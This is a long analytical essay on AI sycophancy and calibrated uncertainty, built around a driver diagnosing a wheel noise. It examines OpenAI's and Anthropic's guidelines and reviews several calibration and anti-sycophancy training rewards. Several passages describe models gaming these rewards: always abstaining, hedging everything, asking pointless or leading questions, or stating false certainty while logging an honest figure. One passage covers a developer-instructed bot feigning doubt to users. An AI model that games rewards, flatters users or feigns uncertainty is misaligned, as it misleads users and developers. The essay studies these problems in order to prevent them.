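The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its root rules. The system, developer and user levels rank below these, and guidelines rank last. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, but a hint is enough to override a guideline. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

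The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default. In the October 2025 version of its guidelines, OpenAI (2025) says that the facts in a reply to an objective question should not vary with the user's phrasing. If the user also states an opinion with such a question, the assistant may ask about it or sympathise with it, but should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". A separate user-level default against lying requires the assistant to be forthright about its confidence and not to deliberately withhold anything that would materially change the user's understanding.

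In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions were only guidelines, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. An impatient "just tell me what a new bearing costs" might therefore be enough to make the model drop the caveat about the tyre. The default against lying should still lead it to keep the caveat, since most drivers would want to know before spending $300 on a part they may not need.

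The February 2025 version also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order is sensible, but it doesn't settle how an unsure assistant should answer, because different scores can fit OpenAI's ranking and favour different answers. Suppose the outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. With a credence of 0.57 in the bearing, a confident answer scores 0.28 on average and a hedged one 0.14, so the assistant should sound more confident than it is. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead, the confident answer averages about −1 and the assistant should hedge.

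OpenAI's worked examples come closer to the driver's case than its rules do. In one, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the approved reply, the assistant says forgiveness is personal and not something it can predict, then offers to talk through rebuilding trust. The rejected reply is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." The assistant has no confident view and the user plainly hopes she will forgive him, but he hasn't claimed that she will.

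The examples under the sycophancy rule are less useful. In one, a user calls a definition of the electoral college "kind of bad" and asks what the assistant thinks. One reply calls the definition great, and OpenAI labels it sycophantic even though it contradicts the user. Another takes up the user's complaint, and OpenAI labels it "not constructive". The example teaches a model not to gush, but not how much to believe a user.

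OpenAI has revised the document twice since the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18 version clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The word "unsupported" matters because it covers premises like the driver's diagnosis, which an assistant can neither correct as false nor confirm.

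The October 29 version replaced that one and organised the guidance around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. This helps with the driver, whose certainty about the bearing isn't a request for arguments supporting that diagnosis. A new subsection covers what the model can learn about people's intentions and preferences from conversations and memories. The same memories could also show whether this driver's earlier diagnoses were right, and that use probably deserves its own rule.

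### Anthropic's constitution

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be calibrated, acknowledge when it doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This applies directly to the driver, since answering "Yes, that's the bearing" would convey too much confidence and "it could be anything" too little.

The constitution also warns against deliberate vagueness, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". A vague answer given to avoid a quarrel is sometimes called epistemic cowardice. An assistant would be guilty of this if it privately thought the tyre much more likely but said "these things are hard to diagnose" to keep the driver happy. Saying "I can't tell a bearing from a tyre by description" is different because it is a definite statement about what the assistant knows.

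Anthropic wants Claude to help people think for themselves and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. The driver is entitled to buy a bearing against advice. But a model could take respect for autonomy as a reason to say only "it's your call", which the driver could easily hear as agreement. The model can respect the decision and still say, before the driver makes it, that a tyre could be making the noise.

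What the constitution's standard of calibration leaves open is how far a user's word should move Claude in the first place. If an assistant's credence really did jump from 0.40 to 0.90 because a lay driver sounded sure, it could report 90% sincerely. It would be conveying exactly the confidence it had. The fault would lie in the update, and a rule about honest reporting doesn't reach that far. (Anthropic does ask for uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, which rules out the jump in principle, but a model still has to know that the driver's certainty is weak evidence.)

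### Changing a stance the assistant never had

OpenAI's rule against changing a stance to agree with the user has a gap here too. If an unsure assistant says "yes, it's the bearing", it hasn't changed its stance on a literal reading, because it had no answer before it adopted the user's.

One repair is to count suspended judgement as a stance. Friedman's argument that suspension is an attitude in its own right supports this. The assistant would then break the rule if it went from "I can't tell" to "it's the bearing" just to agree. But a model, or a person grading its replies, may well not read "stance" that way. It seems safer to write the rule about confidence: a user's belief in a claim should not make the assistant more confident in it than the evidence warrants.

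The word "solely" is also a problem because an assistant inclined to agree can nearly always find another reason to do so. Worn bearings do hum, so it can attribute its change of view to the hum. But its baseline answer already took the hum into account, and only the driver's opinion is new. A better rule would have the assistant identify what it learned after forming its baseline answer and check whether that justifies the whole change.

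### Separating wording from information

OpenAI's other requirement, that facts should not vary with the phrasing, seems to conflict with treating an assertion as evidence. One driver might ask "Is it the wheel bearing?" and another might say "It's the wheel bearing." With the usual likelihood ratio of 2, the assertion should raise the assistant's credence from 0.40 to 0.57. The question is weak evidence too, because the driver thought of the bearing rather than the tyre. If its ratio is 1.2, the credence should rise only to 0.44, so an assistant that gave both drivers the same estimate would be ignoring a difference in the evidence.

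The conflict goes away if "phrasing" means only differences that carry no information about the claim. For two messages m₁ and m₂, that condition is

P(m₁ | true) / P(m₁ | false) = P(m₂ | true) / P(m₂ | false)

When the two ratios are equal, the assistant's credence should be the same after either message. The ratios are presumably equal for "It's the bearing" and "the bearing's gone". They differ for "It's the bearing" and "it's the bearing, it gets louder when I steer left", because the second message also reports a symptom, so the assistant's credence should differ too. "I am convinced it's the bearing" should have the same effect as "It's the bearing" only if drivers who say they are convinced are right no more often than other drivers.

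A simpler way to satisfy both demands is to keep the two parts of the answer separate. The assistant could reply: "From the description alone, I can't tell a bearing from a tyre. You've heard it and you think it's the bearing, so I lean slightly that way." The first sentence should be the same whichever way the driver puts it, and a tester can check this. The second may vary, but it shows that the assistant's lean depends on what the driver heard and thinks.

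OpenAI's text is compatible with this reply. The phrase "solely to agree" lets the assistant change its answer for a good reason, such as the driver having heard the car. But neither of the two sentences on objective questions mentions that a user's opinion can be a good reason, and a model trained on them could learn to ignore users to be safe. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that warnings about users also made models less open to credible sources.

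### An illustrative clause

A clause for this case has to specify when it applies, which replies are acceptable, what may persuade the assistant and what it must disclose. The clause also needs defaults for when the user is an expert, when the user is a layperson and when a mistake would be dangerous.

1. This clause applies when a user asserts something that you could not have confirmed or denied with confidence if they had only asked about it. An insistent user or a heated topic does not turn a settled question into an open one.
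2. You may say how unsure you are and why, give the main evidence for and against, ask a question whose answer could change your advice, or move part of the way towards the user's view. Name the most likely alternative. Do not reply with only "I don't know".
3. Let new observations and reasons move you, and signs that this person is well placed to know. Do not move because of repetition, displeasure or a wish that the claim were true. If the user gives a reason, do not count their conclusion again on top of it.
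4. If the user's opinion has changed your answer in a way that matters to them, tell them so, and tell them what you would have said without it.
5. Normally accept what people report having seen, heard or felt. Give an expert's conclusions more weight within their field, allowing for the chance that they are not an expert. If a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, recommend the check that would settle the matter, whoever is asking.
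6. A user may ask you to assume the claim or argue for it. That is not a reason to believe it.

The first item is probably the hardest to follow. It depends on how the assistant would have answered if the user had given no opinion, but the model has already read the assertion when it applies the clause. A developer could have a separate model remove the user's opinion and answer the remaining question first. Dubois and colleagues similarly had a second model rephrase statements as questions. This requires an extra run for every message, so it might make sense only when the stakes are high enough.

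The clause also needs a level of authority. User level seems natural, since people should be able to say "assume it's the bearing and give me a price". But developers can also override user-level defaults. In one of the October 2025 examples, a developer has told a bot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the reply that OpenAI marks as compliant begins "I'm not sure", which is false because the assistant is sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people this way may break its usage policies. If a garage chain could tell its assistant to feign doubt, or to endorse whatever repair the customer proposed, items 2 and 4 would give that customer little protection. There is a good case for letting developers shorten the disclosure but not reverse it, although OpenAI deliberately limits the number of things that developers can't change.

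### A doctor, a patient and a political claim

Suppose a doctor using a hospital's staff software pastes in notes about a man with chest pain and writes, "This is muscular. Draft the discharge letter." From the notes alone, the assistant gives a muscular cause a probability of 0.85, with a heart attack among the other possibilities. (The figures are invented.) If the doctor is eight times as likely to give this opinion when the cause is muscular as when it isn't, the probability rises to 0.98.

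That is not enough if missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as running an unnecessary blood test. By the same rule as for the bearing and the inspection, skipping the test would then make sense only above 0.99. Under item 5, the assistant should draft the letter and ask whether the blood test for heart damage has come back. The doctor may well have the result already, in which case the question will take a few seconds to answer.

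A patient at home describes the same symptoms and writes, "It's just a pulled muscle." Under item 5, the assistant accepts the description of the pain but gives the diagnosis much less weight, since frightened people often hope for the harmless explanation. With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, its credence in a pulled muscle rises from 0.85 to 0.89. The assistant should say that a pulled muscle is the more likely cause, that it can't rule out a heart problem from a description, and that the patient needs urgent medical care to find out. It should give this advice before asking any questions.

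The assistant should tell both users that the man needs a test, even though one opinion is far better evidence than the other, because the stakes matter more here than the expertise. It would get the first case wrong if its guidelines were simply to trust doctors and resist patients.

In the political example, a user writes, "Raising the minimum wage destroys jobs." People's views on this closely follow their politics, so one more opinion should barely change the assistant's view. If the user adds, "I run a café and had to let two people go", that is good evidence about the café but weak evidence about the economy. A labour economist's opinion would count for more, unless it rests on studies the assistant has already taken into account.

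The assistant should therefore give the same answer it would give to somebody who claimed the opposite. It can explain that the effect depends on the size of the rise and what local employers already pay, and say which way the evidence leans for the kind of rise the user has in mind. It can treat whether higher pay would be worth some lost jobs as a separate question. The standard in Anthropic's constitution for contested political questions is much the same: balanced information without false balance. The clause adds little to this case. Its most useful part here is the second sentence of item 1, because the easiest way for a model to dodge a political argument is to claim that it isn't sure.

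### How much to fix in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic differ over how much of a model's behaviour to settle by rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and the October revision may have widened the gap. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

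OpenAI argues for written defaults on the grounds that working out answers from higher principles on the fly, though often possible in theory, is impractical and makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. Rules are also easier to check. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Rules also make an assistant less susceptible to persistent users. If it decides afresh each time how much a user's certainty is worth, the user can persuade it to give that certainty a little more weight with every message.

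But no list of rules could contain the likelihood ratios, which differ from one driver and one noise to the next. A rule crude enough to apply without thinking, such as "always mention that you might be wrong", produces a blanket disclaimer that users learn to skip. Anthropic also worries that a model may learn something broader from a narrow rule. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This claim about training is speculative, but an assistant that sends every driver to a mechanic regardless of the noise would fit the description.

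A model using its judgement can also wrongly override the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and let the person decide. If a driver has heard about the tyre and still wants the bearing work, the model should help book it.

The guidelines should probably require the assistant to disclose when a user's opinion has influenced its view, but leave the size of the update to its judgement. If the assistant tells a driver "I'm leaning that way because you are", the driver can discount its agreement, even if it gave their lay opinion twice the weight it deserved. Without that disclosure, the driver may count their own opinion twice, even if the assistant weighted it correctly. It is also much easier to check whether the assistant disclosed the influence than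 whether it used the right likelihood ratio.

Worked examples can guide the model's judgement if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Pairs of examples would be more instructive. For instance, two drivers could describe the same hum and name a cause, one after testing the idea on a long bend and the other because of a problem with their last car. The guidelines would give a different reply to each driver and explain the difference.

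Even a good clause only describes what the developer wants. OpenAI banned sycophancy in the Model Spec and still released an excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which *SpecEval* (2025) cites as an example of the gap between specifications and behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the newest version of the Spec either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). On the same day, it adjusted GPT-6 for free users to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. That change may not help the driver, since a model can stop complimenting users and still accept every diagnosis they offer.

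## Rewarding honest uncertainty in training

A written rule such as "say how unsure you are" changes a model's behaviour only if training rewards replies that follow it. Common training rewards often favour confidence and agreement instead. When a driver blames the wheel bearing for a hum, a reply that confidently names a cause can score higher than one that admits doubt, and one that confidently agrees with the driver can score higher still.

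### Why a right-or-wrong score favours guessing

The simplest reward gives a reply 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An assistant with a credence of p in its best answer scores p on average by giving that answer, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Even at a credence of 0.01, guessing scores more on average than admitting ignorance. The score also doesn't depend on how confidently the assistant states its answer, so "it's definitely the bearing" scores the same as "probably the bearing, but have the tyres checked".

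*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under this kind of marking, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Most of the tests developers compete on use it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

The paper is less critical of the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This stage tends to leave the model calibrated, because if the model could predict better by scaling all its higher probabilities up or down together, training would push it to do so. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

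### Charging for wrong answers

The paper's remedy is to deduct points for mistakes. Each question states a confidence threshold, t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the credence is above the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, by answering, so it should abstain. With a credence of 0.8 it would average 0.2, so it should answer.

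For the driver, the threshold could be the 0.83 that followed from the garage's prices, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer five times the reward for a right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that penalties based on real harm would be ideal, but calls them impractical because the harm depends on the task and the user. It recommends stating a threshold in the instructions, even an arbitrary one. If the threshold is hidden, some graders will favor models that guess more and others will favor models that abstain more. If it is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when it is confident enough. A tester can check for this by varying the threshold and measuring how often the model answers and how often it is wrong.

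The paper proposes the scheme for tests, but a developer could use the same score as a training reward. A model that is often wrong early in training can exploit this reward by never answering, which raises its average to 0. It may then get stuck there, because every attempt earns the same score and training has no better attempt to reinforce.

The scheme also gives 0 to "I don't know" even if the assistant adds that the answer is probably one of two parts and explains how to tell them apart. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't cover other ways to signal uncertainty, such as hedging, leaving out details and asking questions.

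### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence, q, with each answer, and make the reward depend on both. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

The squared error is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. An assistant with a credence of p is right with probability p and then earns 1 − (1 − q)². Otherwise it loses q². Its average reward is therefore

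p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the assistant scores highest by stating its actual credence, because (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals the credence. An honest assistant scores p², so it should also choose the answer it thinks most likely. If its credence in the bearing is 0.57, it scores 0.325 by saying so and 0.14 by claiming certainty. If it named the tyre instead, with an honest confidence of 0.29, it would score 0.08.

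| Reply, at a credence of 0.57 | Right-or-wrong score | Penalty scheme, t = 0.75 | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's the bearing, 100% sure" | 0.57 | −0.72 | 0.14 |
| "It's the bearing, 57% sure" | 0.57 | −0.72 | 0.325 |
| "I don't know", at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A proper scoring rule is a score whose average is best when the stated probability is the true credence. Some sensible-looking scores aren't proper. If the developer replaced the squared error with the absolute difference between q and z, a model with a credence of 0.57 would lose 0.49 on average by reporting it honestly and only 0.43 by claiming certainty, so it would learn to exaggerate.

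Even a proper scoring rule can reward a model for giving an answer it knows is wrong. The logarithmic score is proper, but it puts no limit on how much a model can lose. If natural logarithms replaced the squared error, the honest "bearing, 57%" would average −0.11. The model would do better by blaming the radio with 0% confidence, which would score 0 if it knew that answer was false. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted reward avoids this problem if its scoring rule is bounded, as the Brier score is.

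RLCR gives a model little incentive to correct small errors in its stated confidence. Saying 65% when the accurate figure is 57% lowers the average reward by only 0.0064 points, a difference that noise in training could easily hide. Large exaggerations lower the reward far more, so RLCR is better suited to stopping bluffs than to fine-tuning confidence levels.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. When trained only on correctness, the model got 63.0% right with a calibration error of 0.37. With RLCR, it got 62.1% right and the error fell to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, correctness training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. A model whose confidence is off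 by 21 points on average could still badly mislead a driver.

RLCR discourages giving the same cautious number every time. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest. Reporting those credences earns an average reward of 0.41, while reporting 50% every time earns 0.25. But RLCR scores the confidence number in a separate field, so a model could write "that's definitely the bearing" to the driver and put 57% in the field. A developer could close this loophole by having a grader estimate the confidence that the whole reply conveys. A grader that gave credit for any sign of doubt would create a worse loophole, because the model could then get full credit by hedging everything.

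### Changes to the RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with several rewards and found that RLCR could lower accuracy considerably. Their own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses points for any gap between that figure and its confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it loses points for expressing confidence in its reasoning. The table gives averages over mathematics tests for two of the models.

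| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calibration error | Llama-8B accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.2% | 0.54 | 33.2% | 0.63 |
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 52.1% | 0.29 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 56.7% | 0.25 |

RL-ARC recovers most of the lost accuracy and is better calibrated, but its reward is no longer proper. Suppose both extra penalties have a weight of 1. A model that chose its two figures to maximise the reward would then state a confidence of

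p / (1 + p(1 − p))

At a credence of 0.57, this is 0.46. Smaller weights would distort it less. Some of RL-ARC's advantage could therefore come from lowering every confidence, which helps a model that starts out overconfident but would make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

Jenane and colleagues use a different target, the probability of error they calculate from the spread of the model's sampled answers. The model reads the question and an answer it has already given, then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. Its reward is 1 minus the gap between its estimate and the target, and any estimate within five points of the target gets the top score. The plain difference is safe to use as the penalty because the target is already a probability. Training starts after the model has answered, so it can't make the answers worse.

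On general-knowledge questions, this brought the calibration error down to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a reward based on the Brier score alone. On school mathematics, which neither version had trained on, the errors were 3.2% and 33.3%, respectively. The Brier version was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The researchers tested only one small model. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake in every sample, because its answers then agree and the reward teaches it to be confident.

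These methods all reward a single answer, but it would help the driver more to hear that the problem is probably one of two parts. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. In the driver's case, "bearing 57%, tyre 29%" would earn 0.63 on average.

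They tested this on medical cases in which several diagnoses could fit the symptoms. The trained model listed three diagnoses and got 0.77 of them right on average. Three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR got 0.65 right and used more than twice as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the RLCR model. One likely reason is that the reward ignores order, so the model gains nothing by putting the most likely diagnosis first. There is also no penalty for filling a spare place with an absurd diagnosis at 0% confidence. A developer could limit both problems by giving extra credit for the first answer and letting the model stop early.

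### The mix of right and wrong users

The questions in these experiments didn't include anyone's opinion about the answer. If training prompts did include users' opinions, such as "it's the bearing", RLCR would reward the model for stating how often the bearing is at fault when users say that. If those users were always wrong, the best policy would be to rule out whatever they suggest, and if they were always right, it would be to copy them. Either model could look perfectly calibrated in training and then fail with real drivers.

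On the earlier figures, lay drivers who blame the bearing are right 57% of the time, and mechanics 84%. If half of all users in the training data were right, regardless of who they were, the model would learn to trust a mechanic no more than anyone else. The data should instead include users of varying reliability, with clues that help the model tell them apart. Nobody knows the true proportions for real users, so the developer would have to estimate them.

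Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested what happens when training covers only resisting persuasion or only accepting it. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and try to persuade each other with logic, emotion or claims of credibility. The models produced alternative replies at each turn, so each discussion branched. They scored every reply by whether it contained the right answer and how many right answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives. One version learned only from cases where the model should have resisted, another only from cases where it should have given way, and a third from equal numbers of both.

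The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B performed when another model argued for misinformation, and when a user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted the misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

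Training models only to resist misinformation protected them best against it, but their accuracy was poor even before they were challenged. That accuracy also varied widely between the three training runs, so at least one run probably went badly wrong. The researchers then tested their models on discussions where the other speaker was right half the time, so always resisting or always giving way would score about 50%. Three models trained on both kinds of case averaged 63.9%, compared with 48.9% without the training.

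The trained models' choices depended mostly on how plausible each of the two answers was to the model, and little on how confident the other speaker sounded. That works for trivia, where the model's knowledge often includes the answer. It would work less well for the driver, whose opinion is valuable because it rests on a sound the model hasn't heard. The training also taught models when to switch answers, which is different from raising a confidence estimate from 0.40 to 0.57 and explaining why.

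### What preference ratings reward

Where there is no answer key, developers often rely on people's preferences between replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined what such preferences had rewarded in an early Anthropic data set. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features and fitted a model to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, with sounding authoritative close behind, and truthfulness also helped. With everything else equal, a single feature raised the chance that people preferred a reply from 50% to only about 56% at most.

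A reward model that learns from these preferences can pick up the same bias. Sharma and colleagues tested the one used for Claude 2, now a very old model, on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time, though the comparison is a little unfair because the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. An unsure assistant is at a particular disadvantage because it can't fully explain why the user is wrong, and its "I can't tell" may have to compete with a reply that confidently agrees.

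Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training on such a reward changes a model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version of the process, each reply becomes more or less likely by a factor of e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Let m₁ be the average of that factor over replies that agree with the user, and m₀ the average over the rest. It follows that

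odds of agreeing after training = odds before it × m₁/m₀

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a multiplier set by raters' tastes in place of the likelihood ratio. If the multiplier is 3, a model that would have agreed with the driver 40% of the time now does so 67% of the time, while one that would have agreed 2% of the time rises only to about 6%. The bias does the most damage when the model is unsure and almost disappears when the model is confident in its own answer. Unlike a likelihood ratio, the multiplier doesn't depend on whether drivers are usually right about bearings.

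To see how often real reward models have this bias, the researchers took questions on which the user held a false belief. For each one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. So preference training doesn't always make models more sycophantic. But the researchers used only questions on which they knew the user was wrong, so they didn't test how reward models treat questions that nobody can settle.

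Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest this bias would be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. They haven't tested this, but it is a good reason not to let a driver who is certain about the bearing decide which diagnosis was better.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. When log(m₁/m₀)/β is positive, that is the right amount to subtract, because it exactly cancels the multiplier and otherwise changes the training as little as possible. It has two weaknesses for an unsure assistant. The developer has to know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would also discourage the assistant from accepting what a mechanic found. The correction also needs a program that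 detects agreement, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that the program may confuse neutrality with soft endorsement. A model could exploit this by telling the driver how to book the repair without ever saying "yes, it's the bearing".

### Rewards without an answer key

Some rewards avoid both answer keys and human ratings by comparing a model's responses with each other. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) adapts a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The model answers the same true-or-false question several times, and each time also predicts how the answers will split between true and false. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted, and a prediction gets a higher reward the closer it is to the actual split.

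Suppose ten samples all predict an even split on whether the bearing is at fault, but six answer "true". Those six receive a reward of log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and the other four receive log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. Agreeing with the user brings no such bonus if the model already predicts that most of its samples will agree. In the researchers' tests under pressure, the model changed its answer 4% of the time after training with this reward, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The method took considerably more computing than the alternatives that used answer keys.

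The researchers prove that in large groups an honest answer earns more reward than a sycophantic one, but by "honest" they mean that the answer matches the model's own belief. If the model believes a myth about bearings and most of its samples repeat it, the reward does not correct them. A true-or-false answer also hides uncertainty, because the model must choose one even if it leans only slightly towards the bearing. The driver may learn more from the model's prediction of how the answers will divide.

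Atwell and colleagues instead reward consistency with Bayes' rule, which they use to calculate the probability implied by a model's other answers. For BayesSFT, they pick the 600 cases in which the model's stated probability was closest to the implied one, and train the model on them to give the same probability whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. For BayesDPO, they train the model on pairs of probabilities to prefer the more consistent one.

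They tried both methods on a Llama model with only one billion parameters. The table shows how far an opinion moved its log-odds. The extra shift is how much further a user's opinion moved the model than a third party's did.

| Version | Total shift towards the user, asked once | Extra shift for the user | Total shift, five samples | Extra shift, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
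| BayesSFT | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| BayesDPO | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Both methods made the model's probabilities more consistent and reduced the special treatment of users. BayesDPO also reduced the total shift on both measures, but BayesSFT increased it when the researchers sampled five times. Much of BayesSFT's apparent success came from making the model follow third parties more. When asked once, the original model hardly moved for a third party, but after BayesSFT it moved by 0.66. A developer trying to reduce unwarranted deference wouldn't want that change, even though it is fairer to third parties.

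Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. Suppose a model has the steering test backwards and thinks that a hum changes on a bend with 10% of bad bearings and 70% of other faults. If the hum does change, updating consistently from a prior of 0.40 gives a probability of 0.09 that the bearing is at fault, when it should be 0.82. BayesSFT and BayesDPO would both reward the 0.09.

Their target also leaves out the user's opinion, so they train the model to give that opinion no weight. A developer could correct this by treating the opinion as further evidence. The model would estimate how often such drivers blame the bearing when it is at fault and when it isn't, and the developer would reward it for reaching the resulting credence. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.3, that credence would be 0.57. The developer would have to set these estimates before training or check them against real cases. Otherwise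 the model could agree with the driver first and then choose estimates to justify it.

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only after the conversation. If the driver reports back that the garage found a worn tyre, the developer can apply the RLCR formula to the assistant's original 57%. The people who report back may not be typical, since a driver who paid for the wrong part has more reason to write. No later report can settle whether it was wrong to put someone's mother in a home. For that kind of question, a developer could reward the assistant for giving the same facts to users on opposite sides. The assistant could earn that reward by giving everyone the same empty answer, so a grader would also have to check that the facts were useful.

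### Rewarding questions by what follows

A clarifying question contains no answer, so it earns no reward if only the current reply is scored. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues avoided this problem for arguments with a scoring method in which a reply such as "I disagree" can score well if it leads to right answers later. Zhang, Knox and Choi applied the same idea to clarifying questions, judging each one by how well the model's next reply suited a simulated user.

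In the driver's case, asking a question before answering could nearly double the expected RLCR reward. At a credence of 0.57, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.325. Suppose the assistant first asks the steering question from the cost comparison. If the driver says "yes", the credence in the bearing rises to 0.92 and an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.85. If the driver says "no", the tyre is the best answer at 0.58, with an expected reward of 0.34. Weighted by the probability of each reply, the average is 0.62.

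Asking about the car's age, which would move the credence only to 0.62 or 0.50, raises the average only from 0.325 to 0.328. Under this reward, a truthful answer to a question can never lower the average, because an assistant that learns nothing can still give its original reply. A model could therefore ask pointless questions without losing reward. If the developer subtracted 0.05 points for each question, the steering question would still be worth asking, but the one about age would not. The deduction should reflect how much the question annoys or delays a real user, which the developer would have to find out from users.

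Stengel-Eskin and colleagues reward each turn according to the total number of right answers that follow it, so a reply that prolongs a discussion can score higher than one that settles it. They limit this effect by ending the discussion after four turns. For questions, counting only the final answer would be safer.

Simulated users can create further loopholes. If they know the answer and tend to give it away, a model can score well by asking any question. If they agree with whatever the question implies, the model may learn to ask leading questions and then score well for repeating its first guess. Some simulated users should also be unable to answer technical questions, as many real drivers would be. Otherwise the model may learn to ask questions that those drivers can't answer, such as how much play there is in the wheel hub.

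## Testing the behaviour

After training, a developer has to check how the assistant responds when it is unsure and a user asserts a view, such as a driver who blames the wheel bearing. The simplest test is to count how often the assistant changes its answer when a user disagrees. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes one such test, SycophancyEval, in which the user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason. This is reasonable when the assistant knows the answer, but an unsure assistant may be right to change its answer, and the count can't separate good changes from bad ones.

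Suppose four assistants each talk to 200 drivers who disagree with them about whether a hum comes from the bearing or a tyre, and a garage later finds which side was right. In each group of 200, 100 drivers only name a cause, and 30 of them are right. The other 100 also give a good reason, and 70 of them are right. The results in this table are invented.

| Assistant | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right at the end | Brier score |
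|---|---|---|---|---|---|
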